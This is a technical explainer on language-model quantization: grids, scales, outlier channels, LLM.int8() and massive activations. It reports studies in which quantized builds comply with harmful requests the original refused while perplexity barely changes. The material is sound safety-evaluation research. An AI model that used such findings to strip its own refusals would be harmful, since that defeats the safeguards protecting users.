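# How rounding error in low-precision language models reaches refusals and other rarely used behaviours

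## Background: rounded numbers, model internals and refusal

Quantization rounds a neural network's numbers to a coarser grid of values for storage, computation or both. A language model usually has 16 bits for each number after training, and a quantized copy has 8, 4 or sometimes fewer. The copy uses less memory, runs faster and often scores almost as well as the original on the usual measures of quality. But those measures are mostly averages, and researchers have found copies that score as well as the original while complying with many harmful requests that the original refused. A common explanation is that rounding destroys weak or rarely used pathways first. That explanation is hard to test because "rare" can mean several different things in a neural network.

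In this literature, "full precision" usually means the original model in a 16-bit format (bf16 or FP16), which researchers compare with quantized copies. A "build" is a quantized copy made by one method with one set of settings.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are numbers set during training, and even a small model often has several billion of them. Its activations are numbers it computes from each input, mostly by multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. An engineer can inspect every weight before the model runs, but the activations depend on what the user types.

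The model turns each token into a vector, often with thousands of coordinates, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, an error from one layer stays in the stream and reaches later layers unless one of them cancels it. A channel is one coordinate of an activation, key or value vector. Many models have a few outlier channels, whose values are many times larger than those of most other channels, and these cause much of the trouble with rounding.

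Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, converts the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the value vectors in those proportions. The software stores earlier keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

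After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose a token, appends the one with the highest score to the text and runs the model again. A small error in the scores therefore changes the output only if it gives a different token the highest score. The rest of the reply then continues from that token.

### What engineers round, and why

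A quantizer rounds a block of numbers by using a scale to map them onto a grid. The distance between neighbouring grid points is the step. Four bits allow 16 grid points and eight bits allow 256. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. One scale can serve a whole array (per-tensor), one token's vector (per-token), one channel (per-channel) or a small block of channels or weights (per-group). *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single scale for everything is simplest for the hardware but fits the numbers less well. Most of the methods relevant here work on a model that has already been trained. Many need only calibration data, a small set of sample texts on which the quantizer measures activations before it chooses scales or rounded weights.

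The simplest option is to round only the weights. The software stores them in, for example, 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits for the multiplication, which engineers write as W4A16 (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations). This makes the model's files smaller. At 16 bits, nine billion weights would need about 18 GB, while *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-9B at 9.5 GB in an 8-bit build and 5.7 GB in a 4-bit one.

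Smaller weights also save time, because the chip must fetch weights from memory for every token it produces. Under heavy traffic, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and it helps to round the activations too, so that the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers (W8A8). vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, follows this pattern in its *Compression Schemes*, which recommends 4-bit weights for servers with few requests per second and 8-bit weights and activations for busy ones.

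The KV cache takes up memory in addition to the weights, and it grows with the length of the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 channels. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 131 KB, for each token. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes roughly 17 GB, about as much as the model's 16-bit weights. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues found that an 8-bit cache halved the storage for this model and reduced the extra delay that each cached token adds to 54% of its 16-bit value.

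### Formats and defaults in 2026

| Format | Grid | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | Up to 256 evenly spaced values | Weights and activations on servers |
| INT4 | Up to 16 evenly spaced values, with a scale for each small group | Weights only, often by the methods AWQ or GPTQ |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating point, with grid points closer together near zero | Weights, activations and KV cache |
| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating point, one scale per 32 values | Weights of some models as released, such as gpt-oss-120b |
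| NVFP4 | 4-bit floating point, one scale per 16 values and another for the whole tensor | Weights and activations on recent NVIDIA chips |
| GGUF | A file format that can mix several precisions | Weights on desktop and laptop computers |

The scales also take up space. In NVFP4, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, so each value takes 4.5 bits on average before counting the tensor-wide scale. Red Hat (2026) puts the practical reduction in size from FP16 at about a factor of three.

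GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight, the K marks a family of mixed-precision schemes and the M means the medium variant. These schemes use more bits for sensitive arrays, which is partly why the 5.7 GB build of Qwen3.5-9B averages about five bits per weight. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, counted over 200,000 GGUF builds on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models.

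Many people also get Q4_K_M without choosing it. It is the default download in llama.cpp's server program, *llama-server*, according to Debian's manual page, and in Ollama, a popular desktop program built on llama.cpp, according to Hugging Face's documentation. *Download an LLM*, the guide for another desktop program, LM Studio, recommends a 4-bit option or higher if the machine can run it.

Both llama-server and Ollama keep the KV cache at 16 bits unless the user changes a setting. In vLLM, the "auto" option keeps the cache in the model's own data type (vLLM, *Quantized KV Cache*). The server program SGLang has a flag for a quantized cache, which now also supports NVFP4 (SGLang, *Quantized KV Cache*). A desktop user who accepts the defaults runs roughly 4-bit weights with a 16-bit cache. Studies of weight rounding apply directly to that user, and studies of cache rounding to operators who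 have turned on cache quantization.

Two things complicate any comparison between builds. First, the same file can produce different errors on different machines. vLLM's *Quantization* explains that when a chip lacks the right routines, the server by default keeps the rounded weights but runs the activations in 16 bits, and logs a single warning. Second, some models are no longer released in 16 bits. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, gives the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as 865 GB for 1.6 trillion parameters, a little over half a byte each. Outsiders may have no 16-bit original to compare such a model with.

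### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest phase, trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining alone does not make the model reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers add this behaviour afterwards. They usually begin with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example conversations, including some where a harmful request is met with a refusal.

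Developers then train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to predict which reply people prefer. They then adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. When the preferred reply is a refusal, this widens the gap in probability between refusing and complying. As *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) points out, deployed systems still answer some requests they should refuse and refuse some they should answer.

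Whether a model refuses is largely settled at the start of its reply. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, cite earlier findings that safety training acts mainly on the first few output tokens and that a few directions in activation space control refusal. Later studies often track a single refusal direction, the one that best separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers.

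Often one group does this training and another does the rounding. Many GGUF builds, for example, come from third parties. Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card (the document in which a developer reports test results) that gives scores for both the quantized builds and the original.

### Why perplexity and accuracy do not measure refusal

According to llama.cpp's own documentation, people usually measure the loss from quantization by perplexity or by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the build's token probabilities with the original's. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

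$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is typically measured on text such as Wikipedia articles, which contain no harmful requests for the model to refuse. The model also writes no replies during the test. Even if the text did contain a refusal, a change in its probability would barely affect the average. Suppose the text has 10,000 tokens, and the model gives the refusal's first word a probability of 0.6 and the first word of a compliant answer 0.4. If rounding swaps the two probabilities, greedy decoding would produce the compliant answer, but perplexity would rise only by a factor of exp(0.405/10,000), or about 1.00004.

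Rounding can affect perplexity and refusal by very different amounts. When Xu and colleagues rounded the KV cache of Mistral-7B to 4 bits, perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity rose sharply, but the model complied with just 1.7% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. In Qwen-2.5-7B, both perplexity and refusal deteriorated severely. A rise in perplexity can therefore be a useful warning, but a good score does not replace a test of refusal.

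Task accuracy has a similar gap. Kübler and colleagues tested their 8-bit cache on mathematics, science, programming and retrieval from long texts, which measure ability but not refusal. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) ran both quality and safety tests on builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine builds, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst cases were very small models, and language models rather than people judged the replies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems. Still, the result shows that quality scores are not a general substitute for safety tests.

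### Four meanings of "rare"

Some behaviours are rare because users seldom trigger them. On most servers, these include refusal and work on very long prompts. But rounding each weight to the nearest grid point does not depend on how often the weight matters. Frequency of use can affect the result when a quantizer uses calibration data, which may contain few or no examples of the behaviour. Without calibration data, a seldom-used ability may fail for reasons unrelated to its frequency. Kübler and colleagues found that, before a fix was applied, an 8-bit cache cut accuracy on a 128,000-token retrieval task from 91% to 13%. The cause was imprecise addition inside the chip, which became serious only when a sum had very many terms.

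A signal inside the model can also be weak, meaning that its values are small compared with the rounding step or the other activations. A weak signal is not necessarily rare, since the model may use it on every token. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few directions, and that if these carry far less than average energy, rounding noise will swamp them long before it disturbs the vector as a whole. Much of their argument depends on whether these directions do carry so little energy.

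Knowledge can be rare because the training text seldom contained it. Singh and colleagues asked quantized models to define 429 uncommon English words. At the lowest precision, about 2.6 bits per weight, models with under 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before quantization. Accuracy fell more for rare words than for common ones in all eight small models compared, significantly so in six. Most models above about 3 billion parameters largely kept their accuracy, as did Q4_K_M builds of every model with a billion parameters or more. The pattern can reverse for facts. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Wu and colleagues (2026) of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which compression reduced accuracy more on questions about popular entities than on questions about obscure ones. The two studies measure frequency differently and cover models of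 different sizes, so they do not strictly conflict, but rarer knowledge is not always lost first.

A decision's margin is how far the model's score for the chosen option exceeds its score for the alternative. When the margin is small, a small error can change the decision. Researchers call a change in the outcome for one prompt after quantization a flip. The net shift is the change in the overall rate after flips in opposite directions cancel. Hua and colleagues (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21% of individual responses flipped while the aggregate score did not change. The flips clustered on questions where the original model was least certain.

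These properties need not go together. A model may refuse requests for bomb-making instructions by a wide margin even if it meets one only once in a million conversations, and it may choose between two equally good opening words by almost no margin in nearly every conversation. Any of the four properties, or none, could predict what a model loses under rounding. If frequency of use matters, changing the calibration texts should change which behaviours break. If weak signals are the problem, rounding them with a finer step should restore them. If training exposure matters, losses should increase from common to obscure knowledge within the same build. If narrow margins matter, the full-precision model's scores should indicate which refusals will flip.

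## How the rounding step is set, per tensor and per channel

The size of the rounding step determines whether a weak signal survives, and the largest value that shares the scale usually sets the step. A small activation can therefore survive in one build and round to zero in another with the same number of bits.

### From a range to a step

Take a block of numbers whose smallest and largest values lie a distance R apart. With b bits, a uniform quantizer has 2^b grid points and therefore 2^b − 1 gaps between them. If the grid just covers the block, the step is

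$$\Delta = \frac{R}{2^b-1}$$

The quantizer divides each number by the step, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores it. The software multiplies the integer by the step to get an approximate value back.

An asymmetric quantizer stores an offset as well as a step, so that the grid can start at the block's smallest value. A symmetric quantizer centres the grid on zero and needs no offset, which reduces the arithmetic. It normally uses integers from −127 to 127 at 8 bits and from −7 to 7 at 4 bits, so its step is the largest absolute value divided by 127 or by 7. If the largest absolute value is 3.81, the 8-bit step is 0.03, and a value of 1.00 becomes 33 steps, or 0.99. A symmetric grid fits data poorly when the values lie mostly on one side of zero. For a channel that always lies between 50 and 60, the symmetric 8-bit step is 0.47 and the asymmetric one is 0.04.

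The grid can cover less than the block's full range. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes quantizers that end the grid at a percentile, such as the 99.9th, or search for the limits that give the smallest total squared error. Most values then get a finer step, but the quantizer clips the largest ones to the end of the grid. Covering the full range avoids clipping, but a single extreme value then widens the step for the whole block. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023) kept the full range in *SmoothQuant* because earlier work had found that extreme activations matter for accuracy.

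Without clipping, rounding to the nearest grid point moves a value by at most half a step. If the errors spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, they average zero and their mean square is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

A typical error is then about 0.29 steps. Each extra bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the mean squared error to about a quarter.

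The even spread of rounding error is an assumption, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the high-resolution model in *INT v.s. FP*. The model also treats the error as independent of the value. This model is reasonable when the values range over many steps, because a value's position between two grid points is then close to random.

### Values smaller than half a step

The model of rounding error as random noise fails for weak signals. Any value smaller in magnitude than half a step rounds to zero, so the error equals the original value.

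This matters most when a later layer adds up many small values. Suppose the step is 0.47, each of 1,000 channels holds the value 0.1, and the next layer sums them. The noise formula gives each channel a typical error of about 0.14, which is more than the value itself. But independent errors mostly cancel in a sum, so the formula implies a total of 100, give or take about 4. Every channel actually rounds to zero, so the total is zero. The formula can therefore badly understate the error when a signal is spread thinly over many channels.

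*CrossQuant* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of activations that round to zero. With 8-bit activations and one scale per token, the share was about 11% in LLaMA models and between 40% and 55% in the larger models in OPT, an older open family. Setting only those activations to zero and leaving the others unrounded reduced the OPT models' accuracy on five language tasks about as much as rounding all activations to 8 bits. In these models, rounding small values to zero seems to explain most of the accuracy loss from rounding activations.

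The share of values rounded to zero is a less reliable guide across models. When Liu and colleagues varied this share directly, perplexity stayed near the original while the share was below about 19% in OPT and 1% in LLaMA. Yet ordinary 8-bit rounding, which on average zeroes more than 1% of values in LLaMA, raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B only from 5.47 to 5.58. A small OPT model also worked well with about 30% zeros. Presumably some small values matter much more than others, but the experiments do not show what information those values carry.

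### A strong channel beside a weak one

Suppose one activation channel ranges over ±60 and another over ±0.2. If they share one symmetric 8-bit scale, the step is 60/127, or about 0.47. Values with magnitude below about 0.24 round to zero, including every value in the second channel. If the second channel has its own scale, its step is 0.2/127, or about 0.0016. This step is 300 times finer, and rounding changes no value in that channel by more than about 0.0008.

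At 4 bits, the shared step is 60/7, or about 8.6, so even a value of 4 in the strong channel rounds to zero. With its own 4-bit scale, the weak channel has a step of about 0.029. This is 16 times finer than its step under the shared 8-bit scale, so a separate scale can reduce the step more than doubling the bits does. Getting the full 300-fold improvement from bits alone would take about eight extra bits. The strong channel gains nothing from separate scales because it already determined the shared step.

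Xiao and colleagues describe the same effect by counting the levels left to a channel. If channel i has a maximum of m_i and the whole array has a maximum of m, an 8-bit grid leaves the channel about

$$2^8\cdot\frac{m_i}{m}$$

levels. In the example this is 0.85, or less than one level. The outliers that they examined, which appear in large models, were about 100 times larger than most activations, and ordinary channels kept only two or three levels.

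### Which numbers share a scale

The example compares two arrangements, but engineers choose among at least four. The table shows them applied to an array of activations for 1,000 tokens and 4,096 channels, in which one channel is as strong as the one in the example.

| Arrangement | Number of scales | What happens to the weak channel |
|---|---|---|
| Per-tensor | 1 | It becomes zero |
| Per-token | 1,000 | It becomes zero in each token where the strong channel is near its maximum |
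| Per-channel | 4,096 | It survives |
| Per-group, 64 channels of one token | 64,000 | It survives unless the strong channel is in its group |

Per-token scales improve little on a single scale if the same channel is large in every token. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, OPT-66B averaged 69.5% accuracy on four language tasks at 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, its accuracy fell to 33.1% with one scale per tensor and 32.9% with one scale per token, but was 69.4% with one scale per channel. The weights of the layers they plotted had no comparable outliers, which makes weights easier to round.

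Small groups confine the damage. In a block of 32 values, an outlier coarsens the step for 31 neighbours instead of thousands. Chen and colleagues measure the unevenness of a block by its crest factor κ, the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square. For a symmetric grid that reaches Q steps on either side of zero, the step is κ/Q times the root mean square. Under the high-resolution model, the ratio of noise power to signal power is therefore

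$$\frac{\kappa^2}{12\,Q^2}$$

Across the weights, activations and training gradients of Llama-3.1-8B, the 75th percentile of the crest factor was 11.97 when a whole row of an array shared a scale, and 2.96 when each block of 32 numbers did. By the formula above, that reduction lowers rounding error about as much as adding two bits per number.

Imprecise scales can undo part of this gain. The MX formats, which include MXFP4, allow only powers of two as scales. Rounding a scale up to the next power of two can almost double the step, a loss of nearly one bit of precision. NVFP4 uses more precise scales and largely avoids this loss.

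### Why activations rarely have per-channel scales

Per-channel scales worked so well for OPT-66B that it may seem odd to use anything else. The obstacle is integer arithmetic. A layer computes each output by adding up products over its input channels:

$$Y_{tj}=\sum_i X_{ti}W_{ij}$$

Here t is the token, i the input channel and j the output channel. Give each token a scale a_t and each output channel of the weights a scale b_j, and write x and w for the stored integers. Both scales are the same for every term of the sum, so they can move outside it:

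$$Y_{tj}=a_t\,b_j\sum_i x_{ti}w_{ij}$$

The chip can add up integers at full speed and apply the scales once at the end. If each input channel has its own activation scale c_i instead, the formula becomes

$$Y_{tj}=b_j\sum_i c_i\,x_{ti}w_{ij}$$

With per-channel scales, the scale changes from term to term within the sum, so the chip would need to rescale every product before adding it. Xiao and colleagues explain that fast matrix routines depend on an unbroken run of quick operations, with no slower ones in between. Their per-channel result for OPT-66B was therefore a simulation of the rounding error rather than a fast way to run the model.

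Groups offer a compromise in which the chip rescales once for every 16 or 32 products instead of after every product. It adds the integers within one group, rescales the subtotal and moves on to the next group. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier accelerators did not support this directly, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do for several floating-point formats.

The restriction applies only when the chip multiplies the rounded numbers directly. If the software first converts them back to 16 bits, it can use any arrangement of scales. Software usually does this for 4-bit weights, and can also do it for a KV cache. KIVI, one of the cache quantizers that Xu and colleagues tested, gives every key channel its own scale.

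### Integer and floating-point grids

The formulas so far assume evenly spaced grid points. Floating-point grids are finer near zero, so their error is roughly proportional to each value. In the common FP8 layout E4M3, four bits set a power of two and three bits divide the interval up to the next power into eight parts. The step is 0.125 between 1 and 2, 0.25 between 2 and 4, and 32 near the maximum of 448. The error is at most about 6% of the value down to 1/64. Below that, the step stops shrinking, so the error can be a larger share of the value.

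FP8 preserves the weak channel in the example even with a shared scale, but it rounds the strong channel more coarsely than the integer grid does. If the scale maps 60 to 448, the step near a value of 0.2 is about 0.017 in the original units, compared with 0.47 on the integer grid. The step near 60 is about 4.3, nine times the integer step.

Four-bit floating point has too few grid points to do the same. Its positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the scale maps 60 to 6, everything below 2.5 rounds to zero, including the whole weak channel. The 4-bit integer grid is only somewhat worse, rounding everything below about 4.3 to zero.

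Whether an integer or floating-point grid is better depends on how uneven the values in each block are. Chen and colleagues calculated that with 8 bits and blocks of 32, integers have the smaller error when the crest factor is below 7.55, and most real blocks are well below that. In 12 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, 8-bit integers also kept the token probabilities closer to the original than FP8 did. At 4 bits with the same block size, the crossover drops to 2.04, and floating point was better in all 12 models. They compared the probabilities on Wikipedia text, so these results describe typical error, not the effect on refusals.

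### How much error separate scales remove

Xu and colleagues derived a formula for what separate scales save, as part of their explanation of why such scales restore refusals in some models but not in others. Let S be the set of channels that a behaviour depends on. Let R_c be the range of channel c, and R the largest range of any channel. With one shared scale, every channel has the step R/(2^b − 1), so the high-resolution model gives the channels in S a total squared error of

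$$E_{\text{shared}}=|S|\,\frac{R^2}{12\,(2^b-1)^2}$$

where |S| is the number of channels in the set. With separate scales, each channel has a step based on its own range, and the total is

$$E_{\text{separate}}=\sum_{c\in S}\frac{R_c^2}{12\,(2^b-1)^2}$$

Dividing the second total by the first cancels the number of bits. The fraction of the error that separate scales remove is

$$1-\frac{E_{\text{separate}}}{E_{\text{shared}}}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}R_c^2}{R^2}$$

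If every channel in S has a range far below R, the fraction approaches 1. For the weak channel in the example, it is 1 − (0.4/120)², or about 0.99999. The fraction approaches 0 if every channel in S has a range close to R, because the shared step is already close to the one each channel would get on its own. If each range is at least (1 − δ)R, the fraction is at most 2δ − δ², so when every range is within 10% of R, separate scales remove at most 19% of the error.

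The lower limit requires all the ranges in S to be close to R because, as Xu and colleagues note, including the largest channel is not enough, even if every channel in S counts as an outlier. If S has ten channels, one with range R and nine with tiny ranges, the fraction is still about 0.9.

The formula also assumes that the widest channel determines the shared grid. This can fail when channels are centred on different values. Suppose one channel runs from 50 to 60 and another from −60 to −50. Each has a range of 10, so the formula predicts no benefit from separate scales. But a shared grid has to cover a range of 120, so giving each channel its own asymmetric scale would make the step 12 times finer.

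The cancellation of the bits is another weak point, because it depends on the noise model that fails for small values. Once a shared step has turned a weak channel into zeros, a coarser step cannot do any further damage to it. Suppose the channel's values spread evenly over ±m. Its mean squared error under the shared scale is then m²/3, however large the step. With its own symmetric scale and Q steps on either side of zero, the error is (m/Q)²/12. The fraction removed is therefore

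$$1-\frac{1}{4Q^2}$$

Giving the weak channel its own scale removes a fraction 0.995 of its squared error at 4 bits, where Q is 7, and 0.97 at 3 bits, where Q is 3. At 2 bits, where Q is 1, the fraction falls to 0.75, so a quarter of the error remains, while the original formula still gives almost 1.

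## Outlier activations and LLM.int8()

When a strong channel shares a scale with a weak one, rounding can erase the weak channel's values. The damage therefore depends on how many layers and tokens the strong channels, or outliers, affect. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured how widespread these outliers were in ten language models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. They also designed a form of 8-bit multiplication that handles the outliers separately.

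### How outliers spread

Dettmers and colleagues call a channel an outlier feature if its magnitude reaches at least 6 in at least 25% of a model's layers and at least 6% of token positions. Values in most other channels stay between −3.5 and 3.5. The researchers found outliers only in the inputs to the attention matrices and to the first matrix of each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

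These thresholds came from experiments. Perplexity no longer got worse once every channel with values of 6 or more stayed at 16 bits, and under the other two limits, only one channel in the smallest model qualified. The table shows eight of the ten models, ordered by perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The fairseq models come from Meta, and GPT-J comes from the research group EleutherAI.

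| Model | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median size of the commonest outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| fairseq, 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| fairseq, 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| fairseq, 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
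| fairseq, 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| fairseq, 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Outlier values are concentrated in very few channels. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels.

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the outliers reach every layer and more than double in size. But the 6 and 6.7 billion parameter models come from different developers who used different software. The fairseq series has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the change could happen anywhere in that range or gradually across it.

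The change looks smoother when plotted against perplexity. The number of outlier channels never falls as perplexity improves, and Dettmers and colleagues conclude that model size is only one of several causes. The share of token positions with outliers is more erratic, dropping from 47% to 18% before jumping to 75%.

### What happens without them

Dettmers and colleagues set these channels to zero to test whether models need them. In one test, they did this at each attention layer separately, so that damage could not build up, and measured the share of attention each token gives to the token it attends to most. The average share fell from about 40% to about 20%. In another test, they let the change carry through the whole model, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random channels instead lowered the largest attention share by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

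The models depend on their outlier channels. But the random channels held much smaller values, so the comparison does not show that outlier channels matter more in proportion to the size of their values. It is also weak evidence about rounding, because zeroing removes a value completely, while 8-bit rounding changes the largest value on a grid by less than half a percent.

### The algorithm

LLM.int8() combines two ideas. One is to give each token's activations and each output channel's weights their own scale, which Dettmers and colleagues call vector-wise quantization. The other is to take the outlier channels out of the 8-bit multiplication. The split has to come before the software computes the scales, or the outliers would still determine them:

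1. The software looks for activation channels that contain at least one value with a magnitude above 6.
2. It multiplies these channels by the matching rows of the weight matrix at 16 bits.
3. From the remaining numbers, it computes a scale for each token and a scale for each output channel, and rounds the activations and weights to 8-bit integers.
4. The chip multiplies these integers, and the software applies the scales.
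5. The software adds the 16-bit and 8-bit results together.

Let O be the set of outlier channels. In the notation used above for scales and stored integers, the output is

$$Y_{tj}\approx\sum_{i\in O}X_{ti}W_{ij}+a_t\,b_j\sum_{i\notin O}x_{ti}w_{ij}$$

In models with up to 13 billion parameters, O has at most seven members, so more than 99.9% of the values are still multiplied in 8 bits. LLM.int8() reduces the memory BLOOM-176B needs by a factor of 1.96.

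### Accuracy against plain INT8

The next table gives the perplexity of the fairseq models on C4.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| INT8, one scale per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| INT8, scales per token and output channel | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, on an asymmetric grid | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
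| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With one scale per tensor, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted text less well than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. LLM.int8() restored the larger model's original perplexity. An asymmetric grid also removed much of the increase in perplexity, because most outlier channels take values of only one sign.

In these figures, the breakdown appears at a larger model size than in the outlier counts. Using separate scales without the split raised perplexity by 0.91 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.83 at 6.7 billion and 4.03 at 13 billion. The smallest model also did badly under plain INT8, so the problem is not confined to large models. On four language tasks with the OPT family, however, Dettmers and colleagues found that ordinary 8-bit rounding failed from 6.7 billion parameters, with accuracy eventually falling to chance. LLM.int8() kept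 the 16-bit accuracy up to 175 billion.

For the first feed-forward matrix of a 6.7-billion-parameter model, LLM.int8() ran at 0.86 times the speed of 16-bit multiplication. It was faster only in larger models, reaching 1.81 times the speed at 175 billion parameters. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains that a separate path for a few channels breaks up the single dense multiplication that chips perform best. Most research on 4-bit activations has therefore kept every channel on the low-bit path and smoothed or rotated the activations beforehand.

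### Which channels benefit, and which ones anyone tested

LLM.int8() improves precision for the ordinary channels as well as the outlier channels, because separating out the outliers reduces the step size for the remaining values. For a token with an outlier of 58, the median size in the 13-billion-parameter model, plain INT8 uses a step of 0.46, so every value below 0.23 in magnitude becomes zero. After the split, no remaining value exceeds 6 in magnitude. The step is then at most 0.047, roughly ten times finer, and only values below about 0.024 become zero.

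The outlier channels benefit mainly because their weights stay at 16 bits. When an activation is 58, any rounding error in its weight is multiplied by 58. Dettmers and colleagues give two explanations for why plain INT8 fails. Small errors in the outliers may do great harm, or a wide grid may round small values to zero. Their perplexity results cannot distinguish the two, because separating out the outlier channels removes both problems at once. The CrossQuant experiments, which zeroed only the small activations, favour the second explanation for OPT models.

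Dettmers and colleagues tested the outlier channels much more directly than the others. They removed the outlier channels and measured the effect. They also removed small random samples of the other 99.9%, but otherwise checked only whether average perplexity and task accuracy held up when all of those channels were rounded together. They used average perplexity to set the threshold of 6 as well.

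Their results show that the remaining channels tolerate 8-bit rounding well enough for ordinary text and common tasks. They do not show that each of those channels is dispensable, or that refusal survives, because C4 perplexity hardly depends on refusal. The experiments neither support nor rule out the claim that LLM.int8() loses weak features needed for rare behaviours. That claim is less plausible for LLM.int8() than for plain INT8, which rounds weak channels more coarsely.

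### What large activations do

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later found a different kind of extreme value, a single activation that exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four such values appear in the residual stream at a given layer. They appear in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

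Setting these four values to zero at one layer made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average over many texts had almost no effect, with perplexity staying at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model depends on these values, but they act like a constant built into the network and carry almost no information about the particular text.

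The same explanation does not appear to cover the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues, which are large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is large at one or a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the earlier criterion for outlier features to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 respectively, none of them in the channels with massive activations.

Using a separate scale for each token confines the rounding error caused by a massive activation, but not the error caused by an outlier feature.

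Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer) divides its attention among tokens in proportions that sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful, and a sink is a harmless default.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this default arises. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, one or two early layers add huge values to a few channels of the first token. These values stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them. Before each attention or feed-forward step, normalization rescales the token's vector to a standard length. The huge values dominate the rescaled vector, so it is nearly the same for every text, and many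 heads learn to attend to it.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the huge values. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that part of this account holds for only a few models, and that one input channel controls whether the values appear.

### Where outliers come from

Whether a large model develops outliers depends partly on how it is trained. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) asked why 8-bit rounding badly degraded OPT-175B but not the similarly large BLOOM-176B. They trained models with 6 billion parameters from scratch, varying one training choice at a time. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 8-bit rounding reduced task performance by 0.09%, compared with 1.36% with weak decay. Rounding also did more harm to models trained in FP16 instead of bf16, and to models trained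 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

They then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings, and plain INT8 changed its average performance by less than 0.3%. None of the variants had outlier features by Dettmers and colleagues' criterion, and looser versions of it did not clearly predict which models would degrade under quantization.

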